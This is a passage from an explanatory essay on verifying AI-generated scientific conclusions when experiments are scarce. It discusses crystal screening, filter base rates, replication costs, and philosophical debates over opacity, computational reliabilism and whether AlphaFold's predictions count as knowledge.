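# Verifying AI-generated scientific conclusions when experiments are costly

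## What has to be checked, and why experiments cannot check it all

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict new materials, work out the shapes of proteins, suggest drugs, fit equations and interpret data sets, and AI systems produce conclusions faster than laboratories can test them. Verification is any procedure that gives grounds for accepting or rejecting a conclusion. Experiment is the best-known form, but an experiment can cost many thousands of times as much as the prediction it tests, and for some predictions nobody can run one at all. Without an experiment, scientists have to work out what else could justify believing the conclusion.

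Two kinds of system produce these conclusions. One is the trained predictor, a model that has learned from many known cases to give one sort of answer about a new case. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein and gives a confidence score for each part. Other predictors estimate whether a crystal would be stable or what properties it would have, such as its bulk modulus, which measures how strongly it resists compression. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) presents 14.6 million crystal structures with 140 properties. A model in that study predicted a bulk modulus of at least 250 gigapascals, which is very high, for 228,413 candidates.

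A research agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out several steps of a study by itself. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay drawn from interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes how an agent breaks a goal into steps, runs several processes in parallel, calls databases and writes code. The company's agent, Co-Scientist, generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses. Agents often call trained predictors as tools, but the outputs of the two need different checks, because a predictor returns a number or a structure that researchers can score against known cases, while an agent may return a long argument. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leads on Co-Scientist, warns in the essay that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate the whole argument.

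### Four checks on one predicted crystal

A predicted crystal shows how the main forms of verification differ. In *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery*, Parackal, Trybel and colleagues (2026) listed every crystal type of limited complexity that two or three elements between lithium and bromine could form, excluding the noble gases. Each of these "protostructures" specifies a crystal's elements and symmetry but not the exact positions of its atoms. A neural network called Wren estimated the energy of each one, and the team kept 15.7 million. Other models then filled in the atomic positions and adjusted them until the energy reached a minimum.

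The team judged stability by comparing each crystal with its competitors. A crystal tends to break down if some mixture of other substances, with the same overall composition, has a lower energy. If one plots the energies of known compounds against their compositions, the most stable compounds and mixtures trace out a lower boundary, the convex hull. The decomposition enthalpy is the crystal's height above that boundary:

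H_d = H_f − H_f,min

Here H_f is the energy of forming the crystal and H_f,min is the energy of forming the best competing mixture. If H_f − H_f,min is zero or negative, the crystal is predicted to be stable. If the difference is small and positive, the crystal may still be metastable, meaning that it persists although something more stable exists, as diamond does. The screening produced 2,303 new structures for which the difference was zero or negative.

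Derivation means showing that a conclusion follows by logic or mathematics from stated premises, which here would be the equations of quantum mechanics and the arrangement of the atoms. Nobody can solve those equations exactly for a solid, so researchers use density functional theory (DFT), an approximation whose typical error for formation energies is around 100 millielectronvolts per atom. Parackal and colleagues ran DFT on all 2,303 structures. Only 631 stayed on the hull, and the others were within 25 millielectronvolts per atom of it. The team counts those as passing too, because the gap is smaller than the method's error. That is reasonable for choosing candidates, but with an error that large, the calculation cannot show whether those structures are on the hull or above it.

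Empirical validation compares a conclusion with new observations or experiments. To test a predicted crystal, a chemist would combine the elements, heat them, and compare the product's X-ray pattern with the predicted one. A match shows that the crystal can be made, which a calculation of its energy cannot establish. A failure is harder to interpret, since the wrong temperature can spoil the synthesis of a stable compound. The hit rate is the share of tested predictions that experiments confirm.

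Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the same result. Another group would use the team's code and database to look for the same 2,303 structures. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, as when a second laboratory makes and measures its own sample. The National Academies' *New report examines reproducibility and replicability in science* (2019) makes the same distinction. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) adds robustness, or whether a finding holds under reasonable alternative analyses of the original data.

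The difference matters more once agents do the analysis. An agent can quickly try many ways of cleaning a data set and many statistical tests, but *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that this mostly reshuffles hypotheses that the same data already appear to support. If the original measurements were faulty, the same fault affects every rerun.

### Why experiments are scarce

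Price is the most obvious limit. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the American branch of the Protein Data Bank, the world archive of experimentally determined protein and nucleic acid structures, assumes that regenerating one structure would cost an average of US$100,000. The archive has collected more than 250,000 structures since 1971, according to *RCSB protein data Bank*. Scientists deposited just over 20,000 in 2025, which CSA Trust's *Milestone* (2026) reports as a landmark. At that pace, determining structures experimentally for a million predicted proteins would take about fifty years.

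Time is often a tighter limit than money. Errington and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. A completed replication took 197 weeks on average: 30 for designing the protocol, 19 for its peer review, 12 for preparation, 90 for laboratory work, 24 for analysis and writing, and 22 for final review. *The second half of harness design* (2026) puts the cost at US$52,574 per replicated paper.

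Even so, the project completed only 50 of the 193 experiments. The data needed to plan a repeat were public for 4 of the 193, and no paper described an experiment fully enough for the team to write a protocol without asking its authors. Of the 76 experiments that laboratories started, about two-thirds needed changes to the agreed procedure. In one case the cancer cells never reached the required level of gene expression, and the team stopped after repeated attempts. Errington and colleagues stress that such a failure leaves the original claim untested, not refuted. These experiments repeated published human work, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of testing an AI system's hypotheses, but they do show that a laboratory can spend years and money on an experiment and get no answer.

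More money would not remove all the waiting. Google DeepMind notes that automated laboratories still have to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish, and *Scaling Science* (2026) adds that measurements tie up instruments and consume samples. Equipment also limits which experiments are possible. *From Photons to Electrons* (2026) observes that calculating a material's properties takes roughly the same effort whatever its chemistry, but making it depends on the particular compound and apparatus.

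Some facilities are also scarce. For the 2026 round of observing time on the James Webb Space Telescope, astronomers submitted 3,639 proposals asking for 138,460 hours, and 7,700 hours were available. *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*, a page of notices from the telescope's operator, STScI, puts the ratio of hours requested to hours available at 18 to 1. Two years earlier it was about 9 to 1, according to STScI's *JWST Observers Break Their Own Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions* (2024). AI may not be the reason for the increase, but either way, astronomers cannot use the telescope to check most of what they would like to.

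Ethical rules prevent other experiments or cut them short. Researchers may not give people a suspected poison to test a prediction of its toxicity. In one of the cancer studies, euthanasia rules approved by an ethics committee determined how many days the researchers could keep the mice. But the replication protocols called for more animals for the sake of statistical rigour, an average of 30 compared with 24 in the original experiments.

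Finally, some events happen only once. The National Academies state that nobody can replicate a study of an ephemeral phenomenon. If a model explains why a particular star exploded or a particular fault slipped, scientists can compare the explanation with the records and wait for a similar event, but they cannot repeat the event.

### The price of one more hypothesis

These limits do not apply to proposing candidates. Parackal and colleagues used about 16,000 hours of graphics-processor time on their first pass through 39 billion protostructures, or roughly one and a half milliseconds each. The candidates will not run out, either. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, count 245,944 entries in the main database of inorganic crystals made so far. The first 103 elements allow more than a trillion combinations of four,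 which simple chemical rules narrow to about ten billion.

Agents have similarly made written research cheap. *The second half of harness design* reports that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from US$20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 to US$0.07 in October 2024. An early version of The AI Scientist, an agent that goes from an idea to a finished paper, cost about $10–15 per paper with models from 2024, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026).

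Generating one more hypothesis is almost free, but a complete study of it can cost much more, even when all the work is computational. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for computational materials science, estimates that all the language-model calls in a study cost at most a few tens of dollars, but the DFT calculations took hundreds to about a thousand processor-hours. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports an average of $3,765 and two to three days for each of 33 machine-learning problems, with much of the time spent running code and benchmarks.

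Human attention is scarce too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project that spent $800 a month on subscriptions and produced research its team considered worth attention faster than the team could review it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, because few people would put in that effort for nothing. AI has weakened this filter without making checking comparably easier. An author constructs an argument only once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to do the work of checking it.

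These worries are now common in the field. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS devoted a 2026 workshop to the subject, and the abstract of NeurIPS's *AI for Science* addresses how scientists should act on AI-generated claims when the truth is "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable". It covers open-ended hypotheses, imperfect simulators that stand in for experiments, and decisions under limits of cost and safety. Google DeepMind calls agents "conjecture machines" and expects the shortage of laboratory capacity to get worse. The company sells AI and has reason to praise its agents' output, but here it describes a limit on their usefulness. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI widely but get less help from it in the laboratory. Mathematics is the usual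 exception, since software can check a formal proof. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such nearly free checks with biomedical tests, which are slow and costly and may give only part of an answer.

### How much a cheap filter can do

Since laboratories cannot test every candidate, researchers usually apply a cheaper check first and test some of what passes. How likely a passing candidate is to be true depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all candidates that are true. The following numbers are hypothetical.

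Suppose that an AI system proposes 100,000 candidates, 1% of which are true, and a filter passes 90% of the true candidates and 5% of the false ones. The filter lets through 900 true candidates and 4,950 false ones, so the false discovery rate, the share of accepted conclusions that are false, is about 85%. The rate is this high because false candidates outnumber true ones 99 to 1 at the start, so even a 5% error rate among them lets through more false candidates than true ones.

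| Stage | True | False | Share true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| After one filter | 900 | 4,950 | about 15% |
| After another filter with independent errors | 810 | about 248 | about 77% |
| After another filter with identical errors | 900 | 4,950 | about 15% |

The calculation is simplest in odds. The filter passes true candidates 18 times as often as false ones (0.90 divided by 0.05), so it multiplies the odds of truth by 18, from 1:99 to 18:99. A second filter with the same error rates multiplies them by 18 again, to 324:99, or about 77%. This works only if the errors are independent, meaning that a false candidate that passed the first filter is no more likely than any other false candidate to pass the second. If both filters make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. If the second passes 90% of the remaining true candidates but also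 half of the remaining false ones, the share of true candidates rises only to about 25%.

Filtering still saves a great deal of money. At $100,000 per test, testing all 100,000 candidates would cost $10 billion, testing the survivors of one filter $585 million, and testing the survivors of two independent filters about $106 million. However, using both filters would discard 190 true candidates.

Real filters are often far from independent. In the crystal screening, Wren learned from a database of DFT results, the later models were also meant to reproduce DFT energies, and the last check was DFT itself. Each stage can catch earlier models' departures from DFT, but if DFT is wrong about some class of crystals, all the stages may be wrong together. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Matbench Discovery*, that models with accurate energy predictions can still pass many unstable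 crystals, because a small error is enough to make a crystal just above the hull look stable.

Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects hypotheses for trials in patients. They take the replication results as a sign that the machine advances many findings that do not hold up, and they want to know more about the real effects it rejects.

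### Principles and applications

A check is most useful, then, when its errors have different causes from those of the system that made the prediction. Reasoning from accepted theory may provide such a check, but how much it can verify depends on the kind of conclusion.

A principle is a general claim about how a class of things behaves, such as a law or a mechanism, from which many particular results follow. One example is germ theory, which Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, counts among the ideas that changed society because scientists tested them repeatedly. Another comes from the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade finding out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. They found that some of the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. In 2024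 Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five hypotheses within two days and ranked that mechanism first, although the team had not published it. Google DeepMind presents the case as evidence of what agents can do, but Penadés could recognise the right answer at once only because his laboratory had already spent years finding it.

An application is a result that someone obtains by using principles or a trained model on one case. The predicted crystal is an application, and so is a proposal to use an existing drug against liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two drugs to test against fibrosis, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis. Five drugs are too few to rate the agent against the expert, and results in cells may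 not hold in patients. Checking an application like this one requires testing these drugs against this disease, but it doesn't require establishing a new law.

Even when a conclusion only applies accepted principles, scientists can't always check it by reasoning from them. For many crystals they roughly can, within the error of density functional theory (DFT). Many of these crystals are also close relatives of known ones. Negishi and Walsh found that 81–92% of the plausible crystals from five generative models either duplicated a crystal in the training data or could be made from one by swapping elements and letting the atoms settle. Conclusions about a new drug are much harder to check. Accepted chemistry and biology may well determine what the drug does to a liver cell, but nobody can carry out the calculation, so someone has to test it.

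Reasoning alone can verify a new principle only if accepted theory already implies it. In that case a derivation is enough, and the principle is new only in the sense that nobody had worked it out before. Otherwise, reasoning can expose a contradiction or draw out a consequence to test, but it cannot show that the principle is true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, makes the similar practical point that some ideas can be properly verified only by carrying them out, which is expensive.

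Trained predictors such as Wren complicate even the easier case. A physicist who derives a crystal's energy can write down the premises for others to dispute, but Wren estimates the energy using a large set of fitted numbers, so there is no list of premises to examine.

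## Philosophical arguments about trusting a method nobody can follow

The missing list of premises is one form of what philosophers call epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys introduced the idea in 2004, with computer simulations in mind. He defined a process as opaque to a person who does not know every element of it that bears on the justification of its result. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes and refines this definition. Some opacity can be cured, as when a chemist who does not know how a spectrometer works learns how. Humphreys called opacity essential when no human could ever know all the relevant elements.

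Humphreys compared computation with mathematical proof. A mathematician can stop at any line of a proof, decide whether the theorem depends on it, and check it. This survey of the steps justifies the result. Durán and Formanek point out two ways a computation can prevent such a survey. The machine may generate and discard its steps too fast for anyone to see them, or a person may have a full record but lack the time to check it. Nobody has to check everything from scratch, though. Someone who knows how the processor works can take its operation as given, so a program that only prints "hello world" is not opaque to that person.

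Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recounts Humphreys's view that a simulation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. That is plausible for density functional theory. It has too many steps to follow, but each one applies known equations and numerical methods, so a physicist can defend the type of step without watching every instance. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, makes this argument for simulations in general but denies that it extends to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. If someone slowed Wren down, a reader would see a long series of correct multiplications and additions but still not know why its fitted numbers should give the energy of a crystal. Software that checks formal proofs would not help either, because no rule states what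 a fitted number ought to be.

### When an independent test can follow

One response is that the inner workings matter only if scientists are asked to believe an output because the machine produced it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the idea of benzene as a ring came to him from a dream about a snake biting its tail. The dream is not evidence for the ring, which chemists accept on other grounds. Many philosophers of science therefore separate the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which scientists test it. Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that opacity does no harm in discovery, because scientists can take a hypothesis from a network however it was produced, as long as they then justify it without using an opaque system. Koskinen (2023) agrees on this point in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*.

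In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi argues that scientists should use black-box systems for discovery but not for justification. He gives two reasons. First, nobody can say how a system like AlphaFold arrives at its outputs, so he concludes that those outputs cannot count as tested or justified. Second, where an idea came from rarely settles whether it is true, and "the computer said so" only tells us where it came from.

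The first reason is too broad. Kekulé could not have explained how his dream worked, but chemists could still test the ring it suggested. The second is sounder, but Mizrahi himself allows that if an idea's origin does bear on its truth, scientists should assess that origin as part of the justification. He excludes dreams because dreaming is not a reliable method. Researchers can measure how often AlphaFold is right, so its record might count as evidence even though a dream would not.

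Duede's argument and Mizrahi's rule both assume that somebody carries out the test. AlphaFold's public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. At their 2025 pace, laboratories would need about 10,000 years to test them all, so under Mizrahi's rule nearly all of them would remain hypotheses permanently.

That position is consistent, and for some purposes it has few drawbacks. A biologist who uses a predicted structure to choose the next experiment need only think it more promising than the alternatives, without believing it. Many scientists rely on predictions more heavily than this. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, describes drug research in which AlphaFold predicted the protein structure, another program generated molecules to fit it, and a laboratory tested some of the molecules. Nobody tested the structure directly. If a molecule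 binds, the structure was probably about right near the binding site. If it does not, the fault may lie with the structure, the molecule generator or the synthesis. Either way, the only independent justification is an indirect test of a small part of the prediction, and anyone who relies on the rest needs a reason to trust AlphaFold. Duede accepts this, writing that opacity is plainly a problem when only the process that produced a claim could justify it.

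### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism tries to supply that reason without opening the machine. It adapts a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman published in 1979, called process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman later compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup from a reliable machine makes it likelier that the next will be good, while one good cup from a bad machine was only luck. Durán and Formanek apply this to simulations:

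If S believes p as a result of m, and m is reliable, then S is justified in believing p.

Here S is a person, p is a statement about the results of a simulation, and m is the simulation. S does not have to know how m works. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable. Durán and Formanek also require the scientist to have reasons for calling the simulation reliable, and those reasons must themselves come from reliable sources. They admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

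They list four sources. The first is verification and validation, as engineers use the terms. Verification checks that the code correctly solves the model's equations, and validation compares the results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which asks whether quite different models give the same result. Their example is a comparison by Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that simulated individual people and their contacts and one that divided the population into regions connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model had 5–10% more of the population infected, which the team attributed to that model's assumption that people mix evenly. The third source is the history of the techniques, including their failures, and the fourth is expert judgement.

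Some of these sources depend on experiments more than others. Checking code requires no laboratory. Robustness analysis needs only computing time, but models that agree may share a mistake. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, gave their two simulations the same starting conditions, so an error in those conditions would affect both. Validation needs measurements. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that in climate science, where data are scarce, justification rests more on expert knowledge than on validation, and they deny that this lowers the standard. Yet they also describe expertise on its own as a rather weak source, since experts can be idiosyncratic, so scarcer measurements mean relying more on the source they trust least.

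In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types. Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates and how developers built and maintained the system. Scientific practice covers the accepted concepts, theories and expertise they put into it. The social type covers how the research community debates, tests and replicates the output.

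A notorious face classifier shows why Durán wants more than accuracy. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. To check that the network had not memorised noise, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its performance fell to chance. The classifier did well on the first type of indicator, but Durán rejects it because nothing in the system connected the shape of a face to any psychological, social or legal account of crime. Without that connection, high accuracy on a set of photographs could not justify believing that a particular person was a criminal.

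Durán contrasts this with a system from the company BenevolentAI, which combined research papers and biomedical databases into a map of relations between diseases, genes and drugs. The system identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. It used a search method with a good record, and its map incorporated accepted biology about how the virus enters cells. Other scientists then objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team accepted limits on its use. Durán also imagines a version of the system that finds the drug by data analysis alone, with no biology built in. He says scientists should believe that version's result only after they have connected it to what they know about the disease and clinical trials have shown its worth. So under computational reliabilism, scientists still need the expensive experiment when a system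 contains little accepted theory.

### Whether a good record carries over

A reliabilist also has to say which cases the record covers. The hypothetical filter described earlier gave the right verdict on about 95% of all candidates, yet most of those it accepted were false. Whether it counts as reliable therefore depends on whether we measure it over all candidates or only over those it accepted. Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán cites, argues that any claim of reliability needs a method for setting the range of cases it is measured on.

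Researchers usually test a network on examples held back at random from the collection that supplied its training data. Duede argues that success on such a test is not enough to justify relying on the network for cases from outside that collection. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on the held-back examples but behave differently in use, and a scientist cannot tell from the score which kind they have. In many fields, extreme cases are also far more common than a bell-shaped distribution would suggest, so even a large test set leaves many of them out.

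Suppose a model is right about 95% of familiar crystals and 30% of crystals with an unusual kind of bonding. In a batch of 1,000 that includes 100 unusual ones, it is right 885 times, or 88.5% overall. But a chemist searching for new kinds of material is interested mainly in the 100 unusual crystals, and the model gets only 30 of those right.

Durán replies that reliability was always conditional. An indicator of reliability counts in a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it hold there too. A face-recognition system with a good record on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Its users should suspend their confidence until the masks come off or someone adapts the system, but they need not discard it. His medical example in *Beyond transparency* is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States,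 but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors.

The reply answers the objection that failure in a new setting refutes a method everywhere, but it is less useful for deciding when to suspend trust in the method. Anyone can see a mask, but an unusual crystal may give no visible sign that the model's track record no longer applies. The direct way to find out is to make and measure some crystals of that type. A laboratory therefore still has to test a sample from each new range of cases, though it saves a lot by not testing every prediction.

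Zakharova is more pessimistic about AlphaFold. She argues that the usual checks cannot establish its reliability on previously unknown structures, because there is nothing to compare the predictions with and experts know no better. That is true of any single untested structure, but laboratories keep determining new structures, and each one can be used to test a prediction already in the database. This evidence is weaker than it would be from a random sample, because laboratories choose proteins that interest them and that they can handle.

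In 2020, Humphreys raised a different objection, that a method can be right almost always and still make a rare error so bad that nobody should go on calling the method reliable. Durán's main engineering example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, had worked on every earlier flight, but this time a velocity value was too large for the 16-bit number meant to hold it.

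Durán first distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If someone reruns the program under similar conditions and the error disappears, it was random; if it returns, something is wrong with the system. This is a weak test for trained networks because many of them always return the same output for the same input, so a rerun can expose a hardware fault but doesn't explain why the prediction was wrong. For systematic errors, Durán asks scientists to replace a faulty indicator as soon as a better one is available. That leaves errors for which nobody had an indicator. For example, an American system called NarxCare flagged a woman as a likely drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán wants people to check critical outputs and debate them, and concedes that this partly returns the work of justification to humans. A patient has every reason to protest a false flag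 on her record, but there may be no one with a reason to check a wrong structure in a database of 200 million.

### Evidence that links the model to the world

Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that philosophers have worried too much about the inside of the model. She thinks scientists' understanding is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Even a fully transparent model can have this problem. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households on a grid move when too few of their neighbours resemble them, and even mild preferences lead to strong segregation. Anyone can follow every step, but the steps do not show that real cities became segregated this way.

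An opaque model, on the other hand, may have a well-supported link. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles builds on an established relation. Wu and Zhang's face classifier had no such support. By Sullivan's standard, a readable explanation of every calculation would not have made it any better.

This argument holds up fairly well when experiments are scarce, because much of the evidence for a link may already exist. Physics gives strong reasons to think that a crystal's elements and symmetry largely determine its energy, so Wren at least uses relevant properties. But Sullivan is writing about understanding, and evidence for a general link does not show that a particular crystal is stable.

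A model may also fail to use a good link that exists in the world. In a well-known case that Durán describes, a network was supposed to tell huskies from wolves. The animals do differ in fur and shape, so the link looked secure, but the network relied on the snow in the background. Tools that highlight which parts of an input drove the output can expose such mistakes without a new experiment. Opacity therefore still matters, because it hides which link the model depends on. Koskinen adds that if the network remains opaque, nobody can guarantee that an explanation constructed afterwards describes how it reached its result.

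### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Scientists already depend on many things they do not understand, including thermometers and the expertise of colleagues in other fields. Duede concludes that the reasons for relying on either cannot justify relying on deep learning.

Physical instruments are reliable because the world acts on them in a regular way. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation frees an electron from a gas, and that electron frees more until there is a measurable charge. Seventeenth-century astronomers knew too little optics to explain how their telescopes magnified, but they could rely on them once they had found the conditions under which they worked consistently. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure, and scientists rely on them because they know the principles behind it. In a trained network, no direct physical process connects the prediction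 to the crystal or protein it describes, and nobody can state the principles that the network's fitted parameters implement.

Duede overstates the contrast with the telescope. Astronomers also learned the limits of their telescopes by testing, and pointing one at Jupiter went beyond the tests they had made on Earth. They had a reason, though some contemporaries disputed it, to expect light from Jupiter to pass through a lens in the same way as light from a distant tower. A network's users need a comparable reason to expect new cases to behave like the ones already tested. Sullivan's link evidence might provide it for some models.

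Experts differ from neural networks because they can give reasons. A scientist who accepts a colleague's claim assumes that it is supported by good reasons and sound reasoning, but a network returns a number without reasons. Duede still thinks that relying on deep learning can be justified, and that philosophers need a new account of why.

His argument concerns trained predictors more than research agents, which can write out their reasons at length. Koskinen observes that the justification of a scientific claim is public and does not have to resemble the thinking that led to it. If a reader can check an agent's written argument line by line, they can judge it without knowing how the agent produced it. But if the argument depends on an untested prediction, the reader still has to decide whether to trust a method they cannot follow.

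### Who answers for the result

Koskinen thinks that even if scientists could establish a method's reliability, science would also need trust. Researchers work in teams whose members cannot check each other's contributions, and since the 1980s many philosophers, following John Hardwig, have held that such work depends on trust. Trust in this sense differs from reliance because people can betray it, whereas a rope that breaks only disappoints those who relied on it. Scientists have to trust colleagues not to fabricate data, and also to make acceptable choices where values are involved, such as which kind of error to risk.

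Someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers, and a biologist using an unfamiliar microscope trusts the designers who understand it. Koskinen argues that no such person exists for an essentially opaque AI system, because even its developers cannot fully follow it. Nobody can therefore take informed responsibility for how it reaches its results.

Koskinen considers treating the scientist and the system together as one extended agent, with the human responsible for the whole. Some philosophers who accept extended agents require the human to be able to notice when something goes wrong. Koskinen doubts that a scientist could do this with an opaque classifier. In one experiment, researchers designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture. A scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss an equally serious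 error that looked plausible. Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor, since people do not monitor their own memories. Koskinen replies that scientists do not accept a private memory as proof of a claim.

Durán and Formanek take the opposing view that well-grounded reliance is enough. Koskinen agrees that they describe current practice well but objects that they never say who is responsible. Her demand seems too strong if it means that someone must be able to explain every output. A developer can still answer for the training data, the choice of tests and the honest reporting of failures, and an author can answer for having used a system outside its tested range. Scientists could also solve part of her problem by using simpler models that people can interpret. Cynthia Rudin has urged this for high-stakes decisions, though Koskinen warns that making a system more transparent may make it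 less useful.

Her argument becomes stronger when tests are scarce. If many laboratories can test a system's predictions, they will soon expose any misleading account of its accuracy, and outsiders do not have to trust the people who wrote it. If only the developer can afford the tests, the developer's report is everyone else's only evidence that the system is reliable. Anyone who relies on the system must then trust the developer, who may also be selling it.

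### Whether AlphaFold's structures are scientific knowledge

AlphaFold has become the main test case for these arguments because scientists use its untested predictions so widely. Zakharova sets out three claims that each seem reasonable but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
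3. Nothing counts as scientific knowledge if no human being knows it or has any way of accessing it.

The three claims conflict because nobody knows a general principle of protein folding from which the predictions could follow. If AlphaFold has found one, the network stores it in a form no one can read. Zakharova keeps the first two claims and gives up the third.

She defends the first claim by pointing to scientific practice. Scientists use predicted structures much as they use measured ones, and they have accepted other things before seeing them. Astronomers calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and physicists accepted black holes on the basis of general relativity decades before anyone had an image of one. In both cases a known theory supported the prediction, which is why she also keeps the second claim. She does not think a good record is enough.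 Someone who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins still does not know that a particular ticket will lose, and a guru who had often predicted Nobel-winning discoveries would not have produced scientific knowledge by doing so.

To keep both claims, Zakharova has to say that AlphaFold has implicitly grasped a principle of folding and that this principle is already part of scientific knowledge. She draws on Alexander Bird's account, in which scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social institution and no individual has to possess it. Bird requires that an item of such knowledge be expressible as a proposition, that the institution have mechanisms that tend to filter out falsehoods, and that the item feed into further research or action. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle meets all three conditions, because scientists have reviewed the system's performance,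 corrected for its errors and used its predictions in projects such as drug design. Song's *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge* similarly attributes AlphaFold's reliability to the connections its model and predictions have with other scientific products and with the research community.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AlphaFold contains a principle. Zakharova grants this for the sake of argument and leaves open whether the system uses shortcuts that have little to do with how proteins fold. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) offer some support for the assumption in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* The traditional "no miracles" argument holds that the approximate truth of scientific theories best explains why they predict so well, and they argue that a version of it applies to systems such as AlphaFold2. Against this, Mizrahi quotes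 Shi-Jie Chen and colleagues, who say that AlphaFold learned patterns from finished structures and skipped the folding process. They compare this to jumping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why. Accurate predictions alone cannot show whether AlphaFold contains a principle, because a system of shortcuts could also make them, at least for proteins like those it was trained on.

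Known theory is less reliable than the Neptune example suggests. Urbain Le Verrier, one of those who predicted Neptune, used the same Newtonian reasoning to attribute an anomaly in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity later explained the anomaly. Newtonian theory had an excellent record but failed in a new range of cases, as a trained model can.

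A critic could also weaken the second claim, so that an untested prediction may count as knowledge if a method with good filters against error produced it from enough data. Zakharova objects that this only restates that AlphaFold is reliable. But reliability is what matters to a scientist deciding whether to use a structure, and the weaker claim does not require an unseen law of folding. It treats each structure as an application and leaves open whether AlphaFold has learned a new principle.

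Both versions depend on filtering out falsehoods, and wide use does this only if using a wrong structure would reveal the mistake. A crystallographer may find the mistake by comparing a prediction with new X-ray data, and a drug team may find it by investigating why a drug designed to fit a predicted site failed. Using a structure only to suggest an idea, or using one model's prediction as another's input, does not reveal mistakes. For most of the 200 million structures, only other proteins have been tested this way, and whether the results carry over depends on how closely those proteins resemble the one in question.

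## Derivation from accepted theory

If a derivation's premises are true and every step is valid, its conclusion must be true, however little the new case resembles earlier ones. Evidence for the premises therefore supports the conclusion without a new experiment. But doubt about the premises weakens that support. If a derivation uses five premises, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%, and the derivation guarantees only that the conclusion is at least that likely.

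### Proofs too long to read

In mathematics the premises are axioms and definitions, which no measurement could overturn, so a proof can be verified by checking its steps alone. But some proofs have too many steps for a person to check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer work through them.

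The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, but nobody could survey Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Mathematicians had to rely on a machine's work to accept the theorem, which he thought brought an element of experiment into mathematics. Paul Teller replied a year later that surveying a proof is how people check whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken had an ordinary proof that people had to check in an unusual way.

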